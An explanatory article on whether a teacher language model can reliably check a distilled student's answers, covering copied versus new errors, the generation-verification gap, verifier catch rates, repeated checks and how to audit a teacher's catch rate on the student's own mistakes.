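# The generation-verification gap as a safeguard when a teacher model checks its student

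## A teacher model that checks its student

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. In a practice called distillation, developers often use a large language model, the teacher, to train a smaller and cheaper one, the student. Often the same teacher then judges whether the student's answers are correct. But a student picks up some of its teacher's mistakes along with its skills, and the teacher may overlook mistakes that it also makes.

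In one school word problem, James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, each sprint is 60 metres long, and the task is to find how far he runs in a week. He runs 180 metres on each of three days, so the answer is 540 metres. *Trace-of-Thought Prompting* (2025), a study of how large models can guide small ones through a problem, gives an example in which the small model Zephyr multiplied 180 metres by 9 days and answered 1,620. Suppose a teacher model makes the same error on every problem of this form, multiplying the number of sprints by the number of times a week and treating the product as a number of days. A student trained on the teacher's solutions learns the error too. The teacher must then mark the student's answer of 1,620 metres right or wrong.

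The teacher may solve the problem in its usual way, get 1,620 and accept the answer. But the student's solution contains the words "9 days", and a week has seven. A teacher that notices this can reject an answer that it would also have given. The value of the teacher's approval depends on how often language models manage this, and on which kinds of task.

### Answering and judging with one model

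Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The user's text is the prompt, and the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far is the prefix. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the program draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the prefix, a process called sampling. Because the draw is random, a model may answer 540 in eight samples out of ten and 1,620 in the other two, so its mistakes occur at some rate. Developers can instead always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. In the example, greedy decoding would probably produce 540 every time and hide the mistake.

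The same model can also judge answers if given a different prompt. A judging prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and an instruction to decide whether the answer is correct. The reply is again sampled text, either a single word or a longer passage of reasoning that ends in a verdict. A model is called a generator when it produces answers and a verifier when it judges them. In self-verification, a model judges its own answers.

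*A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that a supervisor can supply an answer, judge the student's response, or give probabilities for the next token at the point the student has reached. Distillation relies mostly on the teacher's answers and probabilities, while checking relies on its judgements. A model that is unreliable at answering a question may still be useful for judging answers to it.

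### Two forms of distillation

In the older form of distillation, the teacher writes solutions to a large number of problems and the student trains on that text. The training procedure adjusts the student so that it gives a higher probability to each token the teacher wrote. Developers who have access to the teacher's probabilities can go further and train the student to match them. If the teacher gives token *a* the probability *q*(*a*) and the student gives it *p*(*a*), the quantity to minimise at each position is

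−Σ *q*(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

summed over the vocabulary. It is smallest when *p* equals *q*. No term in it depends on the correct answer. If the teacher gives "9 days" a probability of 0.2, the ideal student does so as well.

A student that trains only on the teacher's text practises only in situations the teacher gets into. If it makes an early mistake, it has to continue from a prefix unlike any in its training. Song and Zheng cite an older result on imitation learning, which shows that a small error rate ε at each step can, in the worst case, lead to a total error that grows with ε*T*² over *T* steps. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a novice gets into.

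On-policy distillation addresses this problem. The student writes its own solution, the teacher computes the probability of each token in it, and training lowers the probability of tokens that the teacher rates much less likely than the student did. One example in the post asks how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan. The right answer is none, since they melt, but the student treated the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, heavily penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the preceding text. A token's score therefore reflects how likely the teacher rates it given the preceding text, so a wrong conclusion can go unpenalized.

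Developers measure how much the two models disagree with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can be computed in two directions. Forward KL, Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*), is large when the student neglects tokens that the teacher would choose. Reverse KL, Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), is large when the student chooses tokens that the teacher would avoid. Both are zero when the two models agree exactly, but until then, a teacher's mistakes have very different effects under each.

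### Why the teacher gets the checker's job

The teacher is already running, and it usually solves more of the problems than the student does. Its help also takes little compute, because it has to process a student's text only once to score it, and on-policy distillation needs no separate grading model. Thinking Machines quotes figures from the Qwen3 developers in which a student reached 74.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems after 1,800 hours of processor time with on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the student only for the outcome of a whole attempt, took 17,920 hours to reach 67.6%. *The Policy Gradient, Bias, and Variance of OPD* describes on-policy distillation as increasingly common and cites public reports on several recent models.

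Developers also use stronger models for more than writing example answers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists preference data and verification among the things that distillation now supplies. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), strong teacher models both generated and ranked the outputs in Zephyr's training data. Using a teacher in both roles can bias the ranking, since *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour students that learned from the judge itself or a related model. This bias towards a familiar writing style is a separate problem from shared mistakes, though the two can add up.

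The evidence suggests that a teacher's token probabilities are a poor substitute for a judging prompt, though using them would take even less compute. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports tasks on which the teacher gave a solution with a wrong final answer a higher likelihood than a correct solution to the same problem more than half the time. Doubling the teacher's size improved this by only a few percentage points. Agreement between the models can also rise because the student falls into repeating itself and becomes easy to predict. In a controlled test in *Mismatch Matters* (2026), sixteen repetitions cut the measured divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, with no gain in reasoning. Explicitly asking the teacher for criticism seems to draw on a different ability. In *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher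 often followed a student's wrong steps when it had to continue them, but most of the errors it flagged as a critic were real.

Safety researchers have proposed similar arrangements. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised learner that plans for the worst case it finds plausible. The learner sometimes defers to a mentor, either a human or a policy known to be safe, and the probability that it defers falls towards zero over time.

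### Copied errors and new errors

A copied error is a wrong student answer that the teacher also tends to give to the same question. A new error is one the teacher would not normally give. The answer of 1,620 metres in the opening example is a copied error. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) gives two real examples of new errors in school arithmetic. One student followed its teacher's steps closely but then computed 28 × 4 as 56. Another reasoned correctly about a tower of blocks but wrote 37 where the problem had 33.

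A teacher that can multiply 28 by 4 has a good chance of catching the first slip. New errors can still be dangerous, because, as Cohen and Hutter remark, a mentor may fail to recognise a course of action that leads to disaster even if it would never take that course itself. But the teacher is at a greater disadvantage with a copied error, since it is itself inclined towards the wrong answer. How well it can check the student therefore depends partly on how much of the student's error is copied.

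The clearest counts of errors that a student shares with its teacher come from particle physics and involve no language models. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) studied classifiers that decide whether a jet, a spray of particles in a collider, came from a top quark. They paired six teachers with five small students and also trained each student without a teacher. They set every classifier to accept half of the genuine top-quark jets, and counted as errors the other jets, called background, that it also accepted. In all 30 pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's errors when distilled from that teacher than when trained without one. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, the student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did, so the jets' difficulty alone cannot explain the overlap.

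Distillation nevertheless removed far more errors than it added. The table gives the counts for one student, a small standard Transformer, when taught by the weakest and the strongest of the six teachers. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Teacher | Student's errors where the teacher is right | Student's errors where the teacher is wrong | Share of the student's errors that the teacher also makes |
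|---|---|---|---|
| ParT (weakest) | 185 without distillation, 87 with | 329 without, 372 with | 64% without, 81% with |
| ParT with extra pretraining (strongest) | 303 without, 100 with | 211 without, 235 with | 41% without, 70% with |

With the strongest teacher, the student's total errors fell from 514 to 335, but most of the remaining errors were now ones the teacher also makes. This is awkward for anyone who plans to use the teacher as a checker, because good distillation mainly removes the errors that the teacher was best placed to catch. Errors can also overlap without copying, which makes no difference to the checker. Even a student trained without any teacher shared 211 errors with the strongest one, presumably because some jets are hard for any model to classify.

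These results on jets may not carry over to language models. The students also saw the true labels in training, which they could use to correct the teacher's errors, whereas a language model trained only on its teacher's text has no other source of correction. And a yes-or-no classifier can be wrong about a given jet in only one way, while two language models can give different wrong answers to the same question.

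Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test on language models in *ErrOPD*. The models had to score eight items and return the scores as a list. The researchers fine-tuned teachers on data in which a fifth of the lists stopped one item early, and these teachers then made the same error in 19 to 22% of their samples. Before training with these teachers, the students made it at most once in 808 samples. The experiment covered four model families and compared ways of training students with the same teacher.

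Students trained on the teacher's text made the error about as often as the teacher did. On-policy distillation with forward KL raised the error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points on average within 42 training steps. With reverse KL, it rose by less than 0.05 points over the same number of steps. The pattern was the same for two errors planted in database queries, one of them a wrong number.

The reason is that reverse KL pulls much more weakly than forward KL on a choice that the student rarely makes. Let the teacher make the error with probability *q* and the student with probability *p*. In a simplified model of the training, the student's log-odds of the error, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), change at a rate proportional to *q* − *p* under forward KL. Under reverse KL, the rate is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two models' log-odds. With *q* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.0007,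 the pull is about 0.4 under forward KL and 0.008 under reverse KL, in the same units. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by strengthening the reverse-KL update to the size of the forward-KL update, only at the point where the list could end early. The students then acquired the error in every run on both model pairs tested.

Both rates reach zero only when *p* = *q*, so the small pull of reverse KL delays the error but doesn't prevent it. When the team trained for 210 steps instead of 42, three of eight runs in one model family came to make the error as often as the teacher. A student that already made the error occasionally didn't need the longer training. In that family, a starting rate of 0.11% was enough for reverse KL to bring the student to at least half the teacher's rate within 42 steps. This matters for errors like the nine-day week, which a small model may well make occasionally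 before any teacher trains it. Greedy decoding could also hide the error. In one family, the students' greedy answers stayed almost perfect while their samples contained the error as often as the teacher's did.

Each of these planted errors depended on a single token. When the team planted a longer error, a false item number of ten tokens, forward KL taught the student to depart from the real numbers but not to reproduce the teacher's false one. Mistakes in reasoning may behave more like this longer error, with the student inheriting a tendency to go wrong at some point but then making its own mistake.

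What happens when imitation succeeds completely is a matter of arithmetic. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse small artificial networks in which the true rule *t*₀ depends on a factor that the teacher *t* cannot represent. The student *s* learns from the teacher alone. Its imitation error is half the average of (*t* − *s*)², and its true error is half the average of (*t*₀ − *s*)². Since *t*₀ − *s* = (*t*₀ − *t*) + (*t* − *s*), expanding the square gives

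true error − imitation error = teacher's own error + average of (*t*₀ − *t*)(*t* − *s*).

If the student imitates the teacher perfectly (*s* = *t*), the last term is zero and the student's true error equals the teacher's. Hara and Hino also prove that the imitation error stays the same however strong the missing factor is, while the true error rises with it. In their calculations, a larger student imitated better, with an imitation error of about 0.09, compared with up to 0.34 for the smallest. But the gap between true and imitation error hardly depended on the student's size, and reached about 0.27 in the most complex case. Someone who watched only the imitation error would think training was succeeding even as the true error stalled at a level set by the teacher's blind spot.

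The algebra holds for any teacher and student whose outputs are numbers, and the same pattern applies to text. The better a student imitates its teacher, the larger the share of its remaining errors that are copied from the teacher, and all of a perfect imitator's errors are copied. A teacher that checks such a student is in effect checking itself. This is why experiments on self-verification are relevant here, and they are far more common than experiments on real teachers and students.

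A teacher may not always make the error that its student copies. The teachers in ErrOPD ended the list early in about a fifth of their samples and got it right in most of the others, so they had at least some ability to tell a good list from a bad one. Whether a language model can use such ability when it judges depends on two questions. The first is whether checking an answer is easier for it than producing one, so that the answers it accepts are correct more often than those it would write. Researchers call this advantage the generation-verification gap. The second is whether the gap, if it exists, extends to copied errors or comes entirely from catching mistakes that the teacher would never have made.

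## What an acceptance by the teacher is worth

A student's answer is more likely to be right once the teacher accepts it, provided the teacher accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. How much more likely depends on which mistakes the student makes and how many of them the teacher accepts. Researchers measure this in several ways, and a verifier can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

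### Four outcomes

Two rates are enough to describe a verifier that answers yes or no: the share of right answers it accepts, and the catch rate, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is one minus the catch rate.

Accepting a wrong answer is a worse mistake than rejecting a right one. If the teacher rejects a right answer, the student can try again or a person can check it, which takes some time. If it accepts a wrong answer, the error goes through with the teacher's approval. Language models seem to lean towards accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models as judges, 60 to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes were of this kind, though this share also depends on how many wrong answers the judges saw.

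### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, wanted to know whether a model can improve by training on those of its own answers that it judges to be good. Their central quantity is the generation-verification gap between a generator *f* and a verifier *g*:

gap(*f*, *g*) = *J*(*f*[*w*(*u_g*)]) − *J*(*f*).

Here *J*(*f*) is the generator's average score over all questions, which is its accuracy if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The verifier has no access to the true score, so it gives each answer its own score, *u_g*. The function *w* turns that score into a weight, and *f*[*w*(*u_g*)] is the generator after reweighting. Reweighting makes the probability of each answer to a question proportional to its old probability times its weight. In the simplest case, the weight is 1 for answers the verifier accepts and 0 for the others. The gap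 is then the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers.

In one of their illustrations, Weng earns $12 an hour for babysitting and works for 50 minutes, so she earns $10. The generator answers five times and gives $10 three times, $6 once and $8 once, so its accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of the $10 answers and the $8 answer. Two of the three accepted answers are right, so the verifier's precision is 66.7% and the gap, precision minus accuracy, is 6.7 percentage points. The gap is positive even though the verifier accepted one of the two wrong answers and rejected one of the three right ones.

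If a generator is right 99% of the time, the gap can be at most one percentage point, however good the verifier is. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gap on each question by the generator's error rate on that question and then averages the results over all questions. For Weng's question, the relative gap is 6.7 divided by 40, or about 17%.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, use a similar quantity called verifier gain, which is the share of accepted answers that are right minus the generator's accuracy. It estimates the improvement from letting the generator try again until the verifier accepts an answer. They tested this estimate on 144 pairs of models, allowing up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain predicted the measured improvement, and did so better with ten attempts than with three.

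Verifier gain can be positive when the gap is zero, because Song and colleagues compare answers to the same question, while verifier gain pools the accepted answers to all questions. Suppose a verifier gives every answer to a hard question the same low score and every answer to an easy question the same high score. Its verifier gain is positive, since answers to easy questions are right more often, but its gap is zero, because it scores all answers to the same question equally. Verifier gain is the relevant measure for someone who receives a single answer from a student.

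The difference matters most for errors that a model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun et al., 2025) calls a wrong answer self-consistent if the model's greedy answer and 15 further samples all have the same meaning. On such a question, the generator in effect gives only one answer, so reweighting its answers can't improve the result. The question therefore adds nothing to the gap, whether or not the verifier detects the error. But a student trained on the teacher's text would be given this wrong answer every time the question came up. The gap therefore leaves out some of the errors that a student is most likely to copy.

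A third measure, generator-validator consistency, has a confusingly similar name. In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often a model's verdict agrees with its own answer. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT gave 15 as the answer to 7 + 8 but called "7+8=15" false. Because a model that always replied "correct" would agree with itself perfectly, on some tasks the researchers asked at random for a right or a deliberately wrong answer, and counted the model as consistent only if its verdict matched the request. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time. A teacher can be consistent and still wrong, as when it answers 1,620 metres to the running problem and then approves a student's 1,620 metres.

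*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures the correlation, over a whole list of candidate answers, between a model's scores as a generator and its scores as a judge. It then trains the judge to rank answers as the generator does. On questions about categories, such as whether a poodle is a mammal, this raised the correlation for one small model from 0.76 to 0.94. The judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones fell slightly, from 97.0 to 93.5 on a scale where 50 is guessing. This kind of training seems a bad idea for a teacher that has to check a student, because the teacher can catch an error the student copied from it only if it rejects an answer it would have given itself.

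A newer method, from *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), avoids this problem by training the generator to follow the judge. It also corrects the generator's score for how common an answer is, because a model may rarely write "myocardial infarction" and still judge correctly that it is another name for a heart attack.

### How a positive gain can hide a poor catch rate

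Consider a solver that is right 80% of the time, and a verifier that accepts 95% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the outcomes are:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 800 right answers | 760 | 40 |
| 200 wrong answers | 120 | 80 |

The verifier gives the correct verdict on 840 answers, so its accuracy is 84%. Of the 880 answers it accepts, 760 (86.4%) are right, a verifier gain of 6.4 points. However, it catches only 40% of the errors.

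An accuracy of 84% is only four points better than accepting everything, which would score 80% on the same answers. *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of how well models produce and check factual statements, corrects for this by counting only how far a verifier's accuracy exceeds that of always giving the more likely verdict. Even with this correction, accuracy doesn't determine the catch rate. A second verifier that rejected all 200 wrong answers and 160 of the 800 right ones would also be 84% accurate, but every answer it accepted would be right.

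The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the gain can be positive even with such a low catch rate. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are 800 to 200, or 4. Acceptance multiplies these odds by the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones, 0.95/0.60, raising them to about 6.3. The gain is positive whenever this ratio is above 1. A verifier that accepted 95% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones would still produce a gain, although it would catch only one error in ten.

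### The error rate after acceptance

The same calculation works for a teacher and its student once it treats copied and new errors separately. Let *w* be the share of the student's answers that are wrong, and *h* the share of those errors that it copied from the teacher. Let *c* be the teacher's catch rate on copied errors, *n* its catch rate on new errors, and *a* the share of right answers that it accepts. Its overall catch rate is

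*d* = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*n*.

Wrong answers that the teacher accepts make up a share *w*(1 − *d*) of all the student's answers, and right answers that it accepts make up (1 − *w*)*a*. The chance that an accepted answer is wrong is therefore

*w*(1 − *d*) / (*w*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *w*)*a*).

Residual assurance is the fall from *w* to this figure. If the figure is as high as *w*, the teacher's approval is worth nothing.

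With the invented but plausible values *w* = 0.10, *h* = 0.7, *c* = 0.3, *n* = 0.8 and *a* = 0.95, 100 of every 1,000 answers are wrong, of which 70 are copied errors and 30 are new ones. The teacher catches 21 of the copied errors and 24 of the new ones, so it accepts 55 wrong answers and 855 right ones. That makes 6.0% of the accepted answers wrong. If the teacher caught copied errors as often as new ones (*c* = 0.8), only 2.3% would be wrong. Because it catches a larger share of the new errors, copied errors rise from 70% of the student's errors before the check to 89% afterwards.

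With these numbers, improving the catch rate on copied errors helps more than improving it on new ones. If *n* rose from 0.8 to 1.0, 5.4% of accepted answers would still be wrong. If *c* rose by the same amount, from 0.3 to 0.5, 4.6% would be wrong. If all the student's errors are copies (*h* = 1) and the teacher catches none of them, the check does slight harm. It only rejects some right answers, which raises the share of wrong answers among those accepted from 10% to 10.5%.

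The formula also shows that distillation can reduce undetected errors much less than it reduces total errors. Distillation cut the student's errors by 35% in the jet classifiers described earlier. If the strongest teacher there could catch 30% of the errors it shares with its student and 80% of the others, the number of errors it missed would have fallen by only 11%, from about 208 to about 185.

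One remedy is to ask the teacher several times and keep only the answers it accepts every time. The system in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) accepts a mathematical proof only if it passes five checks in a row. Extra checks help less when the verifier's mistakes aren't independent. Han (2026) models this case in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. In his model, each wrong answer has its own probability of fooling the verifier, so the errors that survive the first check are mostly the deceptive ones, and the second check is less effective than the first.

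In Han's main example, half of the answers are wrong at the start and the verifier catches 70% of the errors at the first check. If checks were independent, 0.24% of the answers would be wrong after five. With a moderate correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer, the figure is 4.7%, about 20 times as high. If the verifier misses some errors every time, no number of checks will remove them.

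The student above could be at either extreme, since a catch rate of 0.3 on copied errors can arise in two ways. The teacher might have a 0.3 probability of rejecting each copied error every time it checks. Five checks would then reduce the share of wrong answers to 1.3%, assuming for simplicity that the teacher never rejects a right answer. Or the teacher might always recognise the same 30% of the copied errors and never the other 70%. One check would then leave 5.8% of the answers wrong, and even unlimited checks would leave 5.2%. Real verifiers also reject some right answers each time, and Han proves that beyond a certain number of checks this can make the accepted answers worse.

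### Three ways to check an answer

The simplest check is for the teacher to solve the problem again and compare the answers. This needs no judging prompt, but it relies entirely on the teacher's ability to produce answers. If the teacher gives the student's wrong answer in a fraction *r* of its own samples, a fresh solution will disagree with the student, and so flag the error, with probability 1 − *r*. For example, if the teacher counts nine running days in a fifth of its samples, it has an 80% chance of catching the student's wrong answer of 1,620 metres. If it does so in three fifths of its samples, the chance is 40%.

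A majority vote over several fresh solutions strengthens whatever tendency the teacher already has. With *r* = 0.2, a vote of five raises the catch rate from 80% to 94%. With *r* = 0.6, it lowers the catch rate from 40% to 32%, and a vote of 25 lowers it to 15%. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical treatment of combining unreliable solvers, proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the chance that some shared cause has pushed each voter's accuracy below one half. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes this kind of voting as a weak verifier built from the model's own distribution.

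A teacher that checks answers by re-solving the problem will also reject right answers that it can't find itself, including those on types of problems where the student is better.

Tan and colleagues tested how well sampling detects self-consistent errors in four models answering trivia and science questions. The method they used draws several answers to each question and measures how much their meanings differ. They scored it by the probability that it rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

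In the second kind of check, the teacher reads the question and the proposed answer and judges whether the answer is correct. This can work better than re-solving because the answer gives the teacher something to test. Tan and colleagues also asked each model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as a score. On self-consistent errors, this method scored between 0.53 and 0.75 and beat the sampling method in seven of eight comparisons. These scores are too low to rely on, and lower than those on errors that varied. But they suggest that the probability can help detect an error even when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

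A judging prompt doesn't guarantee a separate judgement, though, because models often solve the problem again. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, found that models tended to do this even when the prompt told them not to, so the researchers had to filter out those replies to get checks that judged the answer without re-solving the problem. They then compared both kinds of check on 500 competition mathematics problems, with three small models that checked their own answers. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the factor by which acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right.

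| Model | Kind of check | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | re-solving | 87% | 67% | 2.6 |
| | without re-solving | 77% | 78% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | re-solving | 90% | 67% | 2.8 |
| | without re-solving | 76% | 70% | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | re-solving | 91% | 57% | 2.1 |
| | without re-solving | 83% | 68% | 2.6 |

Checking without re-solving caught more errors than re-solving on all three models, by 3 to 11 points, and made acceptance more informative on two of them. But re-solving's verdicts were about 15 points more accurate overall, so someone comparing the two on accuracy alone would have chosen re-solving, even though it misses more errors.

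The third kind of check looks for a wrong step in the student's working. It can find errors like the nine-day week in the running problem. The olympiad system mentioned above uses a verifier of this kind, which writes a bug report on each proof. The system's developers say the verifier seldom misses a critical error, but they didn't measure how often it does.

*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of step-by-step checking on very hard mathematics, measured how well three models checked their own solutions, using human annotations of every step. Each model agreed with the annotators on a larger share of steps than it had got right when writing the solutions. A verifier that accepted every step would agree with the annotators only on the correct steps, so all three models did better than blind acceptance. This comparison doesn't show how many of the wrong steps they caught.

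Searching the steps for errors also has weaknesses. It can't be done when the student gives only a final answer. False alarms add up, so a teacher that wrongly objects to 1% of correct steps will reject nearly 10% of correct ten-step solutions. A wrong step that would look plausible to the teacher in its own work may also look plausible in the student's.

Some questions have no solution steps to check. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied six models that answer questions about medical images, where the answer often depends on a single visual detail. When the models judged their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones. Solving the question again without seeing the first answer didn't help much, because the new answer repeated or was compatible with the original error in 79.0% of cases. The researchers then turned the disagreement between two answers into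 one narrow question about the image and had the model answer it without seeing either of them. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

Re-solving can be the better use of compute for an ordinary mix of problems. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared majority voting with a verifier trained to write out its reasoning, using an 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics. With 32 verdicts on each solution, the verifier needed only a quarter as many solutions to match the vote. But the verdicts also took compute, and majority voting was more accurate at small compute budgets. This comparison measured average accuracy, though, and for a copied error with *r* above one half, more votes make the result worse. Re-solving also doesn't use the model's ability to check, so if checking is easier than producing,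 only a direct judgement or a search through the steps can benefit.

### Self-verification as the limiting case

If a student imitates the teacher perfectly, all its errors are copied, so *h* is 1 and the catch rate *d* equals *c*, whatever the catch rate on new errors. Its answers are statistically the same as further samples from the teacher, so the relevant gap in the notation of Song and colleagues is gap(*f*, *f*). For *w* = 0.10, *c* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.95, 7.6% of the accepted answers would be wrong, compared with 6.0% for the student that copied only 70% of its errors.

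Real students usually fall short of this, and some of their errors are new, so a teacher will probably check them somewhat better than it checks itself. Jin and colleagues found that all six models they tested accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models. The odds were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, after adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how deceptive each generator's errors were. Lu and colleagues also found that gains were smallest when a model checked itself.

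A student can be harder to check than a perfect imitator of the teacher if it always makes mistakes that the teacher makes only most of the time. Suppose the teacher gives a wrong answer in 60% of its samples on half of the questions and in 20% on the other half. One fresh solution from the teacher then catches half of a perfect imitator's errors. A student that always gives the teacher's most likely answer, as one using greedy decoding might, is wrong on exactly the questions where the teacher is usually wrong, so a fresh solution catches only 40% of its errors.

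### Measuring the catch rate on copied errors

The catch rate *c* can be measured directly with questions whose right answers come from a source other than the teacher. If the teacher supplied the reference answers, its own mistakes would count as correct.

The first step is to collect the student's wrong answers and find the copied ones. For each question the student got wrong, the teacher answers about 20 times without seeing the student's answer, and the fraction of samples with the same wrong answer estimates *r*. Both models should sample, as Li and colleagues recommend for audits of distilled students, because greedy decoding can hide a copied error. With 20 samples, the chance of missing an error that the teacher makes 20% of the time is about 1%. For an error it makes 5% of the time, the chance is 36%, so rare copied errors can be mistaken for new ones.

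The errors have to be the student's own. Han makes this a condition for any such measurement, because a verifier may be excellent at spotting random mistakes and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. The catch rate on wrong answers made by changing a digit in correct ones would be closer to *n* than to *c*, though such answers would be easy to produce by the thousand.

Next, the audit mixes the copied errors with right answers. Otherwise a teacher that rejected everything would get a perfect score. Ideally, each copied error is paired with a right answer to the same question, so that the teacher can't do well just by rejecting answers to hard questions. The mixture also provides *a* for the formula.

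The teacher then judges each answer in a fresh conversation, with no indication of who wrote it, as in the tests by Jin and colleagues. Leaving out the author's name may matter less than starting a fresh conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that stating who wrote a piece of code barely changed a model's ratings of it, while models became much more lenient when the code appeared as their own earlier turn in the conversation. This leniency does not appear in every task. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models accepted corrections to their own drafts about as readily as other models did, when a program had confirmed that the corrections were right. Still, a fresh conversation takes almost no extra effort, and it removes one possible explanation for a low catch rate.

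Asking for two verdicts on each answer is worth the extra compute. According to Han's analysis, two are enough to estimate the correlation between repeated checks, and so whether a second check by the same teacher would add much. Reporting *c* separately for different values of *r* is also useful, because re-solving alone would catch a fraction 1 − *r* of the errors, and judging has an advantage only where the teacher's catch rate is higher than that.

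The share of answers that a verifier accepts is a biased estimate of the share that are right, though it is often read as accuracy. The verifier in the table of 1,000 answers accepts 88% of the answers of a solver that is right 80% of the time. The measured rates can correct this bias. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an adjustment from medical statistics, which estimates accuracy as (accepted share + catch rate − 1)/(catch rate + acceptance rate on right answers − 1). Here that is (0.88 + 0.40 − 1)/(0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.80, the true accuracy. The adjustment works only if the two rates were measured on the same kinds of answer as those being checked, which is another reason to measure them on the student's own errors.

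The number of copied errors in the audit limits its precision. If *c* is near 0.3, a sample of 300 copied errors is enough to estimate *c* to within about five percentage points. If the teacher catches all 300, the audit would support an upper limit of roughly 1% on the teacher's miss rate, at 95% confidence, because a teacher with miss rate *m* would catch all 300 with probability (1 − *m*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *m* is about 1%.

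Collecting even 300 copied errors can take thousands of questions. A student that is wrong on 10% of questions, with 70% of its errors copied, has to answer about 4,300, and one that is wrong on only 1%, with 90% of its errors copied, has to answer more than 33,000.

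## Why checking can be easier than answering

Early work on language models largely assumed that checking an answer is easier than producing one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) mentioned in passing that verification is "a simpler task than generation in general". Their employer, OpenAI, was slightly more cautious in its summary, calling verification "often a simpler task".

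Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned one GPT-3 model to write solutions to school word problems and a second to judge them. To train the judge, they drew 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 problems and marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer. On a new problem, the system wrote 100 solutions and returned the one the judge rated highest. This improved results about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

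The judge, however, was trained on some 750,000 marked solutions, while a teacher that is only given a judging prompt may have had no such training. The judge's checking also seems to have been rather superficial. A large solver with a small judge did better than a small solver with a large judge, and Cobbe and colleagues suspected that the judge relied on coarse heuristics. Results got worse when it had more than 400 solutions to choose from, presumably because a longer search turned up more wrong solutions that it scored highly.

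Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, argue that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them. This is their reply to an objection they raise themselves, that a model able to recognise a flaw should have avoided it in the first place. They trained the same models to summarise what a text says on a given topic, to predict whether a summary has a flaw, and to describe the flaw. They compared these abilities on one scale by measuring the quality of a single answer against that of the better of two, chosen either by the model's own prediction or by the severity of the flaw described in its criticism.

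Both ways of choosing beat the single answer on every task the models could do at all. On summaries and logic puzzles, the models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at describing the flaw, while on addition and reading comprehension the reverse was true. The models are long out of date, but the distinction still matters if a teacher is expected to give reasons for rejecting an answer. Saunders and colleagues also conceded that evaluation is not always easier. Evaluating a plan for solving climate change, for example, raises economic questions that may be no simpler than the original one.

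### Answers that come with a cheap test

Some problems are easier to check than to solve, whether or not a language model is involved. A filled Sudoku grid is right if it keeps the printed clues and each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Checking the rows, columns and boxes takes 27 short tests, however hard the puzzle was to solve.

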